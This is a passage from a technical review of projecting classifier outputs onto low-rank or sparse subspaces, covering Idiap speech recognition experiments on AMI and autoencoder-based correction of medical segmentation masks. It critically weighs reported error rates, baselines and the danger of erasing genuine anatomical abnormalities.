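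Grouping similar outputs before the low-rank step is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the groups are right. Suppose noise makes the network label quiet consonants as silence. Grouping by top class would put these frames among thousands of real silences, and the low-rank step would make them even more like silence. Luyet and colleagues expect their method to reduce errors from mismatched conditions, but they tested it only on ordinary Numbers'95 recordings. There is no evidence yet that it helps with noise, echo or a new microphone.

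Correcting outputs in groups also causes a delay. A set of 1,000 frames contains about 10 seconds of speech, and collecting enough similar frames can take much longer. The delay is acceptable for transcribing stored recordings, but not for live captions.

### The cost of thousands of classes

The dictionary used for sparse coding grows quickly with the number of classes, because it needs more atoms and each atom has more entries. For the 557 senones of Numbers'95, a dictionary with 100 atoms per senone contains about 31 million numbers. For the 4,007 senones of AMI, the same scheme would need about 400,000 atoms and 1.6 billion numbers, 52 times as many. Stored in full at four bytes each, these would take up 6.4 gigabytes.

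Speed is a bigger problem than storage. To choose atoms for a frame, a straightforward sparse coding algorithm compares the output with every atom. One round of comparisons for AMI takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, whereas the speech network itself has fewer than ten million weights. Even a single round therefore costs more than 160 times as much as producing the output in the first place. Sparse coding may need many rounds, and speech has about 100 frames per second. A modern graphics processor could handle this, but the correction would dominate the cost of the recogniser. (Autoencoders avoid the search by training a network to compute the weights directly.)

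Searching only a shortlist of atoms, such as the 5,000 that belong to the 50 most probable senones, would reduce the computation. But if the network had given the right senone a very low probability, the shortlist would leave out its atoms, and the method would fail on some of the frames that most needed correction.

Dighe reports that his attempts to use the full dictionary on AMI were "not fruitful", and he blames the size of the dictionary and the slowness of group-sparse coding. The large improvements from the complete method therefore come only from a small task with a vocabulary of at most 30 words. On AMI, he used the dictionaries only for training recordings, where the forced alignment identifies the senone, so sparse coding has to search only that senone's atoms.

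## Training a new network on projected outputs

Projection with known senones can clean only the training outputs, so the Idiap researchers trained a second network to produce similar outputs directly from the sound. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the single-senone labels from forced alignment, known as hard labels.
2. Run the teacher on the training recordings and store its posterior vectors.
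3. Project each vector with the principal components or the dictionary of its aligned senone.
4. Train a student network from new random weights, with the same sound features as input and the projected vectors as its training labels, known as soft targets.
5. Use only the student on new recordings.

Engineers often use this kind of training to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Here the student is as large as the teacher, and the aim is to make it more accurate. Recognising a new recording takes no more computation than before, because the student must produce the corrected outputs itself.

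### What the student can learn

If $\mathbf{q}$ is the soft target for a frame and $\mathbf{p}$ is the student's output, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, the loss is the ordinary log loss. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, so training raises the logit of every class whose probability is below its target. If the target gives a related senone a probability of 0.22 and the student gives it 0.10, training on the soft target raises the student's probability, whereas training on a hard label for the correct senone would lower it.

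The student never sees the label that determined the projection. If frames with the same sound have different labels, their soft targets differ too, and the loss is lowest when the student outputs the average of those targets. With unlimited training data and a flexible enough network, the student would therefore output

$$\mathbf{p}(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\mathbf{q}^{(k)}(x)$$

where $\mathbf{q}^{(k)}(x)$ is the teacher's output after projection with the subspace of class $k$.

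In the earlier four-class example, the teacher's output was (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05). Projection gave (0.67, 0.22, 0.05, 0.05) with the first class's subspace and (0.04, 0.04, 0.80, 0.11) with the third's. Suppose 60% of the frames that sound like this belong to the first class and 40% to the third. The ideal student then outputs (0.42, 0.15, 0.35, 0.08), which is almost the same as the teacher's original output. Most of the difference between each projected target and the teacher's output comes from the label and averages out, even though each target looks much cleaner.

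The student improves on the teacher if the teacher's probabilities were wrong. If 80% of these frames belong to the first class, the ideal student outputs (0.55, 0.19, 0.20, 0.06), which moves probability from the third class to the first. But hard labels would also teach a network that the first class is more common here. Any advantage of projected targets over hard labels probably comes from limited training data. Soft targets show which senones besides the labeled one should get some probability, so the student may need fewer examples to learn how senones relate.

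### Word error rates on headset recordings

The main test used the headset recordings of the AMI meetings, with the 4,007-senone network as the teacher. The dictionaries had 500 atoms for each senone. Three publications report word error rates for students of this teacher.

| Training targets | 2016 paper | 2017 paper | 2019 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (the teacher) | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
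| Unprojected soft targets | 32.0% | not reported | 32.0% |
| Dictionary projection | 31.6% | not reported | 31.6% |
| PCA projection | 31.9% | 31.6% | 31.2% |

Projection should be judged against the row for unprojected soft targets, because a student trained on the teacher's raw outputs already makes 4 fewer errors per 1,000 words than the teacher. In the thesis, projecting those outputs with dictionaries removes another 4 errors, and using PCA instead removes another 8. The abstract of the journal version, *Low-rank and sparse subspace modeling of speech for DNN based acoustic modeling* (Dighe, Asaei and Bourlard, 2019), compares the students only with networks trained on hard labels. In that comparison, PCA's whole reduction of 1.2 percentage points appears to come from projection, although a third of it needed no projection.

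The size of the gain from PCA is also uncertain. The three publications kept different shares of the variability (80%, 90% and 70%), and their PCA students differ by up to 0.7 points. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.8 points that PCA gained over unprojected targets in the thesis. In the 2016 paper, PCA gained only 0.1 points. Dighe and colleagues attribute their improvement between 2016 and 2017 to better tuning, but some of it could be chance, since none of the publications reports repeated runs.

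The dictionary result is the same in 2016 and 2019, though the thesis may repeat the earlier experiment. The tuning curve for the dictionary is more convincing than the one for PCA. On development recordings, the word error rate was lowest, at 29.4%, with a sparsity penalty of 0.1, and rose steadily on both sides, to 29.7% at 0.01 and 30.0% at 1.0. We would expect this if a weak penalty left errors in place and a strong one removed useful information.

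Dighe also checked whether the new probabilities had merely changed how the search for words discards unlikely paths. All the systems used the same search settings, and on part of the development data the number of paths they considered stayed in the same range. So the lower error rates probably reflect better probabilities rather than a more thorough search.

Students trained on PCA-projected outputs also beat stronger teachers. With 5,000 senones and better alignments, the word error rate fell from 30.9% to 30.2%. In the later system, with 3,992 senones and six hidden layers, it fell from 30.5% to 29.4% with PCA, but only to 30.4% with dictionaries. Neither comparison includes a student trained on unprojected soft targets. If such students gained 0.4 points here too, soft targets alone would account for over half of the improvement in the 5,000-senone system, and dictionary projection would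 have cut the gain in the later system from 0.4 points to 0.1.

### Adding recordings without transcripts

A student can also label recordings that nobody has transcribed. Dighe and colleagues ran their students on about 70 hours of meetings from another collection, ICSI, and on 100 hours of audiobooks from Librispeech. They combined the students' unprojected outputs, used as soft targets, with the projected AMI targets and trained new students on the combined data. The table gives word error rates on AMI.

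| Training recordings | PCA | Dictionary | Unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI only | 31.9% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| AMI and other meetings | 31.2% | 31.6% | 32.5% |
| AMI and audiobooks | 31.2% | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| AMI and both | 30.9% | 31.7% | 32.4% |

The new targets in the last row came from students that had already trained on the extra meetings. The extra meetings improved the PCA students by up to one percentage point and made no real difference to the dictionary students, but they erased the unprojected students' entire gain over hard labels.

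Dighe and colleagues speculate that dictionaries are flexible enough to capture peculiarities of the AMI recordings, such as the microphones and rooms, which don't carry over to other collections. The few directions that PCA keeps would mainly describe how senones resemble one another, which should hold in any collection. They expect dictionaries to do better if some labelled recordings from the new conditions are available for learning the atoms.

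No experiment tests this conjecture directly. The dictionaries never process the new recordings, so any dependence on AMI conditions would have to come through the student. A simpler possibility is that the PCA student had more room to improve in 2016, since it started 0.3 points behind the dictionary student. That can't be the full explanation, because in the thesis the PCA student started ahead, at 31.2%, and still improved to 31.0% with the meetings and 30.9% with the audiobooks.

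Those later gains are much smaller, though. In the 2017 paper, extra recordings lowered the error rate from 31.6% to 30.7%. The best PCA students in all three publications finished between 30.7% and 30.9%, and those that started with lower error rates gained less. The stronger 5,000-senone system stayed at 30.2% whatever recordings Dighe and colleagues added. They think this system could already handle differences between speakers because its senones and alignments came from speaker-adapted features. On this view, extra recordings mostly help a weaker system handle more voices.

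### Sequence training before and after projection

The results so far come from networks trained to classify one frame at a time. The sequence-discriminative training used at Idiap instead lowers the expected number of wrong senones over the competing paths the recogniser considers. Dighe tried applying it to the teacher before projection, and to the student after it had learned from the projected targets.

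| Training targets | No sequence training | Sequence training of the student | Sequence training of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 32.4% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Unprojected soft targets | 32.0% | 28.8% | 29.4% |
| PCA projection | 31.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Dictionary projection | 31.6% | 28.2% | 30.2% |

(The hard-label row has no separate student, so both kinds of sequence training give the same network.)

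Sequence training of the student works well. After it, projection still lowers the word error rate by 0.5 or 0.6 points relative to unprojected soft targets. Unprojected soft targets now lower the rate by 0.8 points relative to hard labels, which is more than half of the total improvement. PCA also no longer outperforms dictionaries, which is another reason to give little weight to a difference of 0.4 points between single runs.

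Projection does harm when the teacher is sequence-trained. The PCA student makes 11 more errors per 1,000 words than its teacher, and the dictionary student makes 6 more. The damage must come from the projection rather than from training on single frames, which could have kept the students from learning what the teacher had learned about sequences. The unprojected student was also trained on single frames, and it was slightly better than its teacher. For these outputs, Dighe's best PCA and dictionary settings were the ones that left them unchanged.

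The effect was milder in the stronger system, where the sequence-trained teacher and a student trained on its raw outputs both had a word error rate of 28.2%, and the PCA student had 28.5%. Dighe points out that projection handles each frame separately, so it may break up patterns that sequence training had created across neighbouring frames.

Readers can easily credit projection with too much when a system combines it with other improvements. Dighe and colleagues report total reductions of 4.3 points (from 32.4% to 28.1%) and 3.7 points (from 30.9% to 27.2%) for two systems that combined PCA targets, extra recordings and subsequent sequence training. Sequence training alone, applied to the original networks, achieved reductions of 2.8 and 2.7 points.

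### Distant microphones

AMI's distant recordings are a harder test, partly because their training labels are worse. A distant microphone may pick up background speech, and forced alignment can then match words in the transcript to the wrong sounds. To avoid this, a network can take the distant recording of a frame as input and learn from a label or soft target derived from the synchronised headset recording.

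Dighe compared targets from the two sources. Every network in this table received distant recordings as input in training and testing, and went through sequence training.

| Source of the training targets | Hard labels | PCA projection | Dictionary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant recordings | 54.4% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| Parallel headset recordings | 52.1% | 51.5% | 50.0% |

Dictionaries raised the word error rate by 1.3 points when distant recordings were the source. Dighe plausibly attributes this to the poor alignments and the poor network that produced the outputs. A dictionary learned from outputs full of errors will contain atoms that represent those errors, and the projection then reproduces them. PCA lowered the rate by 1.3 points with the same outputs and alignments, perhaps because a few linear directions can't represent as many of the errors.

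With headset recordings as the source, dictionaries gave the best result, 2.1 points below hard labels. This is the largest gain after sequence training in any of the AMI comparisons, but it is unclear how much of it comes from projection, because no student was trained on unprojected headset outputs. Dighe omitted this baseline on the grounds that unprojected soft targets had not significantly improved results on headset speech. His own results there show a gain of 0.4 points without sequence training and 0.8 with it. Unprojected soft targets could help even more on distant speech, because echo mixes neighbouring sounds and a hard label can represent only one of them.

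Dighe takes the good dictionary result as evidence that a nonlinear model is especially useful for matching echoing speech to senones. This is in some tension with the conjecture about untranscribed recordings, that dictionaries are too closely tied to the conditions they come from. Both ideas could be true, because here the student trained on distant recordings and could learn how the conditions differ. But each was proposed after the fact to explain a single pattern.

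The advantage shrank in other types of network. Dighe tested two kinds of recurrent network, which carry information from frame to frame, and a time-delay network, which combines frames over a longer stretch of speech. Most of the benefit in these networks came from having parallel recordings. Hard labels from the headset recordings lowered error rates by 3.6 to 4.5 points compared with hard labels from the distant recordings, and projected soft targets from the headset recordings lowered them by another 0.4 to 1.2 points. The error rate of the best network, which processes the recording in both directions, fell from 54.2% to 49.7% with hard headset labels and to 49.3% with either kind of projection.

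These experiments also don't test the hardest part of distribution shift, which is handling conditions absent from training. The students trained on distant-microphone recordings from the same corpus as the test recordings. The results therefore support projected targets as a way to train for a known condition when clean parallel recordings exist, but they don't show that a student trained only on headset recordings would perform better on a new microphone.

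### Mutual information and the true label

Word error rates depend on the language model and the search as well as on the network. To judge the probabilities on their own, Dighe, Asaei and Bourlard (2017), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of DNN-HMM Acoustic Modeling*, measured the mutual information between the network's outputs and the true senones. Let $Q$ be the aligned senone of a frame and $Z$ a senone drawn at random according to the frame's posterior vector. Their mutual information is

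$$I(Z; Q) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid Q), \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_k P(Z = k)\log_2 P(Z = k)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures the uncertainty about $Z$ in bits, and $H(Z \mid Q)$ measures how much remains once the true senone is known. Dighe and colleagues estimated both by averaging the posterior vectors over all frames of the AMI development recordings, then separately over the frames of each senone.

The network's own outputs carried 5.08 bits of information about the true senone. Dictionary projection raised this to 5.92 bits and PCA projection to 6.50. A network that gave every aligned senone a probability of 1 would have reached 8.84 bits. This looks like strong evidence that projection recovers information the network had missed.

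But the true label determined the subspace for every frame, which can raise the mutual information without any real improvement. Suppose two senones are equally common, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 on 80% of each senone's frames and 0.05 on the rest. The average output for frames of the first senone is (0.77, 0.23), and the mutual information is 0.22 bits. Now replace every output with the normalised exponential of its true senone's average log posterior, which is what PCA projection does if it keeps no directions. Frames of the first senone all get (0.85, 0.15), and the mutual information rises to 0.40 bits, even though the new outputs contain information only about each frame's label, not its sound.

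Dighe and colleagues acknowledge that they needed the true labels to select the subspaces, so they couldn't test the projected outputs directly in speech recognition. Instead, they trained two student networks on them, one with PCA targets and the other with dictionary targets. Both students had a word error rate of 31.6%, even though the PCA targets seemed to carry 0.58 bits more.

Dighe's thesis also includes the student networks in the analysis. It uses posterior vectors that depend on the whole recording, so its figures aren't comparable with those above.

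| Outputs | Mutual information (bits) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 6.975 | 32.4% |
| Dictionary projection with true labels | 8.158 | not measurable |
| PCA projection with true labels | 7.663 | not measurable |
| Dictionary student | 6.987 | 31.6% |
| PCA student | 6.999 | 31.2% |

The dictionary student retained about 1% of the increase and the PCA student about 3%, as expected if most of the increase came from the labels, which the students can't see. PCA projection reduced the uncertainty about the output given the true senone from 2.92 bits to 0.06, so the label almost completely determined the output. The ranking of the two methods also reversed between the paper and the thesis, which is another reason not to use these figures to choose between them.

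Dighe interprets the students' small increases as a sign of better modelling, but they are too small to be strong evidence of it. A network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters as the original had 6.981 bits, slightly more than the original, yet its word error rate was worse, at 33.0%. A sequence-trained network had 6.999 bits, the same as the PCA student, but a word error rate of only 29.6%. The students' lower word error rates are better evidence that they improved.

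The analysis also tests the hidden Markov model's assumption that each frame depends only on its current senone. It measures how much the previous senone reveals about the output when the current one is already known, so lower is better. In the thesis, projection with true labels lowered this value from 0.388 bits to 0.199 with dictionaries and 0.008 with PCA. The labels can explain this drop too, because if the current label nearly determines the output, the previous one adds little. The students scored 0.386 and 0.391, close to the value before projection. A low value also doesn't prove that a network is good. In the 2017 analysis, a network with no hidden layers scored better than the original (0.176 against 0.206) but got 52.0% of words wrong.

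### Stronger recognisers then and now

Dighe's best headset result with projected targets is 26.8%, from the six-layer network after sequence training. Dighe's thesis cites a 2016 system by Povey and colleagues that had already reached 22.4% on the headset recordings, and 46.1% on the distant recordings without parallel headset data. That system combined a time-delay network with lattice-free MMI, which trains on whole utterances from the start. Better training and a better architecture had therefore improved results more than projection did.

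Dighe leaves combining projection with lattice-free MMI as an open question. His results with sequence-trained teachers suggest that it would not be straightforward. Projection helped when it came before sequence training, but lattice-free MMI has no earlier stage of frame-by-frame training whose outputs one could project. The remaining option would be to project the outputs of a separate teacher and pretrain the network on them.

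Current recognisers make far fewer errors on AMI. In March 2026, Cohere (2026) reported a word error rate of 8.15% for its Transcribe model. In *NLE*, Dekel, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM system in which a language model edits a draft transcript. Its word error rate was 8.3% on the headset recordings and 21.4% on recordings from a single distant microphone. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports 8.50% on the standard AMI test and 7.29% on a cleaned close-talk version, though the pretraining data for one component of its system included AMI.

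Current results can be compared only roughly with the Idiap figures. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rules used for most current results. These rules standardise numbers and spelling and remove fillers such as "uh" and "um", which can lower the error rate on unscripted meetings, where fillers are common. The training data differ even more. The IBM system was trained on about 70,000 hours of speech, including AMI, while Dighe's networks were trained on about 80 hours. Even with that much training data, the IBM system makes 2.6 times as many errors on the distant recordings as on the headset ones.

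Projection is also harder to apply to the newer systems. The first part of the IBM system still outputs a posterior vector for every frame, over 384 character-based units instead of thousands of senones. But training sums the probabilities of all possible alignments between the audio and the transcript, so it doesn't assign each frame a single class. Anyone projecting the system's outputs would first have to choose an alignment.

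## Reconstruction with autoencoders in speech and medical imaging

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. After training on a classifier's outputs, it corrects each new output in a single pass. It does not require a class for every output, as projection onto principal components does, or a long search, as sparse coding does.

### How an autoencoder projects

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of hidden values $\mathbf{h}$ called the code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts both to bring $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$.

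An autoencoder loses some information when its code has fewer numbers than its input. Training keeps the patterns that many examples share, because they reduce the error most. A code of two numbers can only produce reconstructions on a two-dimensional surface, so the network acts as a projection onto that surface. The surface can curve if the network has several layers, but it is flat if the network has one hidden layer and a linear decoder. Kabil (2023) cites a 1988 proof that the best such network finds the same subspace as PCA, in the Idiap doctoral thesis *Sparse Autoencoders for Speech Modeling and Recognition*.

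Unlike orthogonal projection, an autoencoder doesn't always return the nearest point on the surface formed by its possible outputs. Training makes it approximate that point only near the training examples, and passing the result through the autoencoder again may change it. The encoder is itself a neural network, so it can also extrapolate badly on unfamiliar inputs.

A code at least as wide as the input creates the opposite problem, because the network can simply copy the input, errors included. One remedy is to penalise active hidden values:

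$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert_1, \qquad \mathbf{h} = f(D^{\top}\mathbf{x}), \quad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{h}$$

Here $f$ is the activation function of the hidden units, and Kabil uses the same matrix $D$ in the encoder and decoder. The objective is almost the same as in sparse coding, with the columns of $D$ as atoms, but the autoencoder computes the weights with one multiplication by $D^{\top}$ instead of searching for them.

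Multiplying by $D^{\top}$ instead of using sparse coding makes the weights less selective. Suppose two atoms of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an output equals the first atom. Sparse coding gives weight only to the first atom, while multiplying by $D^{\top}$ gives 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, because the second also resembles the output. Training can move atoms apart, but related senones tend to produce similar outputs.

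### Senone scores from a stronger recogniser

Kabil tested autoencoders on recognisers trained with lattice-free MMI, a combination Dighe had not tested. Headset recordings and single distant microphone recordings from AMI each had their own recogniser and autoencoders. The recognisers had only 176 senones, and their word error rates were 19.2% for the headset recordings and 41.1% for the distant microphone.

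The autoencoders took the network's 176 log-likelihood scores for each frame as input, shifted so that the highest was zero. The narrow version compressed them to 100 hidden values for headset speech and 120 for distant speech. The wide version had 1,760 hidden values. The search for words then used the reconstructed scores instead of the originals. Kabil also trained small classifiers to recognise the phoneme in each frame from either the original scores or an autoencoder's hidden values.

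| Version | Headset word error rate | Distant word error rate | Headset phoneme accuracy | Distant phoneme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 19.2% | 41.1% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| Narrow autoencoder | 19.1% | 41.4% | 81.5% | 58.6% |
| Wide, no penalty | 19.2% | 41.0% | 82.3% | 60.8% |
| Wide, sparse | 19.2% | 40.9% | 82.5% | 63.7% |

The largest drop in word error rate was only 2 errors per 1,000 words, on distant speech, and half of that drop appeared without any sparsity penalty. Kabil argues that training on whole utterances had already made the scores hard to improve. Another likely reason is that the autoencoder, like PCA, keeps mistakes that recur in the outputs it learned from.

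Phoneme accuracy on distant speech rose by 2.7 percentage points with the sparse code. A wide code without the sparsity penalty did no better than the original scores, so width can't explain the gain. The hidden values are computed from those scores, so they add no information. The sparse code probably made the existing information easier for a small classifier to use, and a larger classifier might have found it in the original scores.

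The penalty also produced no hidden values of exactly zero. On a sample of distant recordings, it raised the share of values close to zero from 13% to 21%.

One of Kabil's analyses comes close to a test of distribution shift. It averaged the hidden values for each senone, then checked whether senones with similar averages were also similar sounds, such as "s" and "z". For the sparse autoencoder trained on distant speech, all the matches with a similarity of at least 0.9 were similar sounds, on both headset and distant recordings. For the one trained on headset speech, only 66% were similar sounds on distant recordings, so the patterns learned from clean speech carried over only in part.

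In the earlier *Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Speech Recognition*, Kabil and Bourlard (2022) trained a senone classifier on the sparse codes. Word recognition improved when the search used a weighted combination of the new scores and the original ones. This suggests that the two sets of scores contain partly different errors. It is weaker evidence for the autoencoder itself, because averaging two classifiers often helps anyway. A fairer test would combine the original scores with those of a classifier trained directly on the original scores.

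Autoencoders may be more useful on a recogniser's input than on its output. In *From Undercomplete to Sparse Overcomplete Autoencoders to Improve LF-MMI based Speech Recognition*, Kabil and Bourlard (2022) applied them to the acoustic features that go into the network, and every design they tried improved recognition on AMI.

### Repairing damaged masks

In medical image segmentation, the output is a mask that labels each pixel as organ or background. Masks suit this kind of correction better than senone scores do. The user knows in advance which organ the mask should show, so there is no class to guess. The autoencoder can also learn from masks that experts drew, which don't contain the segmentation network's mistakes.

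The Dice coefficient and the Hausdorff distance are common measures of how closely two masks match. The Dice coefficient is twice the area the masks share, divided by the sum of their areas, so it is 1 for identical masks. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point on either outline to the other outline. A small stray blob far from the organ hardly changes the Dice coefficient but greatly increases the Hausdorff distance.

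Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Post-DAE*, trained an autoencoder to restore correct organ masks that they had deliberately damaged. They added or removed random shapes, thickened or thinned the organs, and swapped labels near the borders. The autoencoder received the damaged mask and had to produce the original, so copying the input was no longer a good strategy. Its code was also narrow, reducing about a million pixels to 512 numbers for lungs. The lung masks came from a collection of 247 chest X-rays, 70% of which were used for training.

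The table shows the effect on masks from random forests, an older kind of classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Original masks | Dice | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs, basic features | 0.781 → 0.865 | 91 → 32 |
| Lungs and heart, shallow trees | 0.858 → 0.922 | 102 → 64 |
| Lungs and heart, full trees | 0.956 → 0.951 | 72 → 61 |
| Left ventricle of the heart, MRI | 0.46 → 0.47 | 28 → 24 |

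Poor lung masks improved a lot. The best masks lost a little overlap with the true masks, probably because the code can't store every detail of an outline, but the repair also removed their stray blobs and holes. The ventricle masks were so poor that they contained little information for the repair to use, and their overlap hardly changed.

Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similarity between the artificial damage and real errors. They also found that the lung autoencoder improved masks from a second X-ray collection, which shows that the lung shapes it learned transfer between collections. The segmentation models had trained on the second collection, so this result doesn't test segmentation under shift.

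### Moving a heart to the nearest valid shape

A denoising autoencoder usually produces plausible masks but can't guarantee them. Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, added explicit rules. For one view of the heart they wrote 16 criteria, which forbid holes, duplicated chambers and a left ventricle that touches the right one, among other things. A mask that breaks any rule goes through four steps:

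1. An encoder turns the mask into 32 numbers.
2. A search finds the nearest of 4 million stored codes, all of which decode to valid hearts.
3. A second search moves the mask's code towards that neighbour, and looks for the shortest move that gives a valid heart.
4. The decoder turns the new code back into a mask.

This works only if the points between two valid codes are mostly valid too. With an ordinary autoencoder, 65% of the shapes decoded from points between the codes of two real hearts broke a rule. Painchaud and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which fills the gaps between examples by encoding each shape as a distribution over nearby codes. They also aligned the hearts and trained the model to predict each slice's position in the heart from its code. Together these changes cut the share of invalid shapes to 1.25%.

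They then corrected the results of 11 segmentation methods on MRI scans of 50 patients, about 1,080 images. Each method had produced between 55 and 572 invalid masks, and the correction left none. For the most accurate method, which had 128 invalid masks, the Dice coefficient fell only from 0.926 to 0.923. Just passing those masks through the autoencoder would have left 21 of them invalid.

Correcting a mask can produce a valid heart shape that doesn't match the patient's heart. For the least accurate segmentation method, all 572 invalid masks became valid, and the Hausdorff distance fell from 27.5 to 10.2 mm. But the Dice coefficient fell from 0.800 to 0.752, and the average error in the right ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat, rose from 16 to 22 percentage points. These figures contradict Painchaud and colleagues' claim that their correction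 method doesn't worsen the overall scores of inaccurate methods.

The guarantee also has exceptions on ultrasound images, where two corrected masks from one method still broke a rule. Painchaud and colleagues trace this to an original mask so poor that the software aligned the heart sideways.

### New scanners and hospitals

The 2020 experiments mostly corrected segmentation models on familiar kinds of image. In *Learning a Sampling-Free Variational DNN Plugin from Tiny Training Sets*, Pal and Awate (2026) tested a successor on images from other hospitals and scanners. Their autoencoder, VarDeepPCA, learns from 150 expert masks of one organ, chosen to cover a wide range of shapes. It represents each mask as a mixture of a few learned patterns, 16 for the heart muscle and 8 for the rim of the optic nerve.

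The correction passes the faulty mask through the autoencoder once, then searches for the mixture whose decoded mask best matches the autoencoder's output. The search brings the result closer to a true projection, but it can't restore a real feature that the autoencoder has removed.

Pal and Awate applied the method to the masks of 15 existing segmentation systems. The table gives averages over these systems. Boundary error, in pixels, is a version of the Hausdorff distance that ignores the most extreme 5% of points. Dice is given as a percentage.

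| Test images | Boundary error | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, same source as training | 4.6 → 3.8 | 87.7 → 88.6 |
| Heart, first new source | 13.6 → 7.2 | 74.5 → 75.8 |
| Heart, second new source | 13.2 → 8.0 | 75.5 → 77.5 |
| Eye, same source as training | 6.8 → 5.6 | 89.5 → 90.9 |
| Eye, first new source | 12.6 → 8.1 | 77.6 → 80.4 |
| Eye, second new source | 14.1 → 8.8 | 67.5 → 70.2 |

This is much better evidence of a benefit under distribution shift than anything in the speech experiments, but the size of the benefit depends on the measure. On the first new heart collection, the boundary error was 9.0 pixels higher than on familiar images, and the correction removed 6.4 of them. Dice was 13.2 points lower, and the correction recovered only 1.3.

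Stray blobs probably explain much of the difference. On that collection, correction reduced the boundary error of U-Net, a standard network, from 28.6 pixels to 7.2. The error of PHISeg, a more robust system, fell only from 7.3 to 6.7. Simply keeping the largest connected region can also remove stray blobs, so some of the gain may not require a learned model of shape.

Pal and Awate also report calibration, using a variant of the ECE, for three systems that estimate their own uncertainty. On the first new eye collection, VarDeepPCA reduced the calibration error of all three from 0.32–0.40 to 0.13. It replaced the original uncertainty estimates instead of recalibrating them. The originals were the spread among 20 sampled masks, and the new ones come from VarDeepPCA's decoder.

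*Retrieval-Augmented Correction for Generalist Medical Image Segmentation* (Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another recent method, GRACE. It retrieves a verified mask of the same organ with a similar shape, then gives it to a network along with the faulty mask and the original scan. The same network handles many organs. GRACE was evaluated on 18 datasets, three of which supplied neither training data nor stored masks. It raised the Dice coefficient by up to 0.35 for weak segmentation systems, which averaged 0.386 before correction, but the average change was small for a strong system that started at 0.932.

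The retrieved mask accounts for only part of the improvement. When Marcianò and colleagues blanked it out, the network lost 40% of its gain on the most severely damaged masks. Transfer to a type of scan absent from both the training data and the stored cases was only partial, and depended on the organ.

### When the unusual shape is real

Larrazabal and colleagues demonstrated the main danger of these methods with 38 chest X-rays of tuberculosis patients. Fluid or other disease can hide part of a lung on an X-ray. Radiologists had drawn two masks for each image. One covered only the visible air, and the other covered the lung's expected outline, with the hidden parts filled in based on the healthy side.

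Post-DAE moved the air masks significantly closer to the expected outlines, which Larrazabal and colleagues call both an advantage and a limitation. The change would help a doctor who wants to see the full extent of the lung, but a doctor measuring how much of the lung still contains air would get too large an answer, because the missing region that indicated disease would have shrunk or disappeared.

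More training on healthy lungs can't solve this. Suppose one patient's mask lacks the bottom of a lung because the segmentation network failed, and another's lacks the same region because fluid fills it. If the two masks are identical, any method that takes only the mask as input must return the same result for both patients, so it can't repair the first mask and also preserve the second.

Painchaud and colleagues reduce the danger by changing only the masks that break a rule. They set the rules' thresholds so that every clinically relevant mask in the training data, which included diseased hearts, counted as valid. A malformation absent from the training data could still break a rule, and the method would then replace it with the nearest valid shape.

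VarDeepPCA relies on anatomy staying largely the same between hospitals while the images change. This is reasonable for a new scanner, but less so for a hospital that specialises in rare heart defects. The narrow code makes this requirement stricter. For fetal heads, Pal and Awate's code has three numbers that must sum to one, so the corrected masks can vary in only two independent ways. The correction will change an unusual head shape outside this two-dimensional family, even if the original mask was right. Average boundary errors could therefore improve even if such rare cases get worse.

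GRACE could in principle tell the two lung patients apart, because it also receives the scan. But this exposes it to the same changes in scanner and image quality that caused the original network's errors, a problem that mask-only methods avoid. GRACE is also trained to restore artificially damaged masks to the expert's version, so it would have to learn to tell from the scan whether a gap in the mask is real.

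## What projection does to confidence and when it adds errors

A repaired mask can show a plausible lung and still be wrong about the patient. Projected probabilities carry a similar risk, because a vector with less probability on odd classes looks better even if it is no closer to the truth. The Idiap papers call such outputs "enhanced", but outputs can improve in three ways: their top class can be right more often, they can help a recogniser find the right words, or their probabilities can match observed frequencies more closely.

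### Better words without better probabilities

Identifying senones and phonemes more accurately doesn't necessarily improve word recognition. Classifiers that Kabil and Bourlard trained on sparse codes identified both more accurately, but the gains in word recognition came from combining the new scores with the original ones.

Word errors and calibration are connected even more loosely. The search for words gives every path through the senones a score,

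$$\kappa \sum_t \ln \frac{p_t(q_t)}{P(q_t)} + L$$

where $q_t$ is the path's senone at frame $t$, $L$ is the contribution of the language model and the moves between states, and $\kappa$ is a weight that engineers tune. Halving every logarithm and doubling $\kappa$ leaves all the scores unchanged, so the recogniser returns the same words. For two equally common senones, however, halving the logarithms turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. A calibrated recogniser and a badly overconfident one can therefore have the same word error rate.

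When only the probabilities have changed, as in the white-noise experiment on Numbers'95, a lower word error rate means that correct word sequences outscored competing ones more often. But it doesn't show whether senones with a probability of 0.8 were right 80% of the time. Some of the gain could even come from sharper probabilities having more influence relative to the language model, which a higher $\kappa$ would also achieve.

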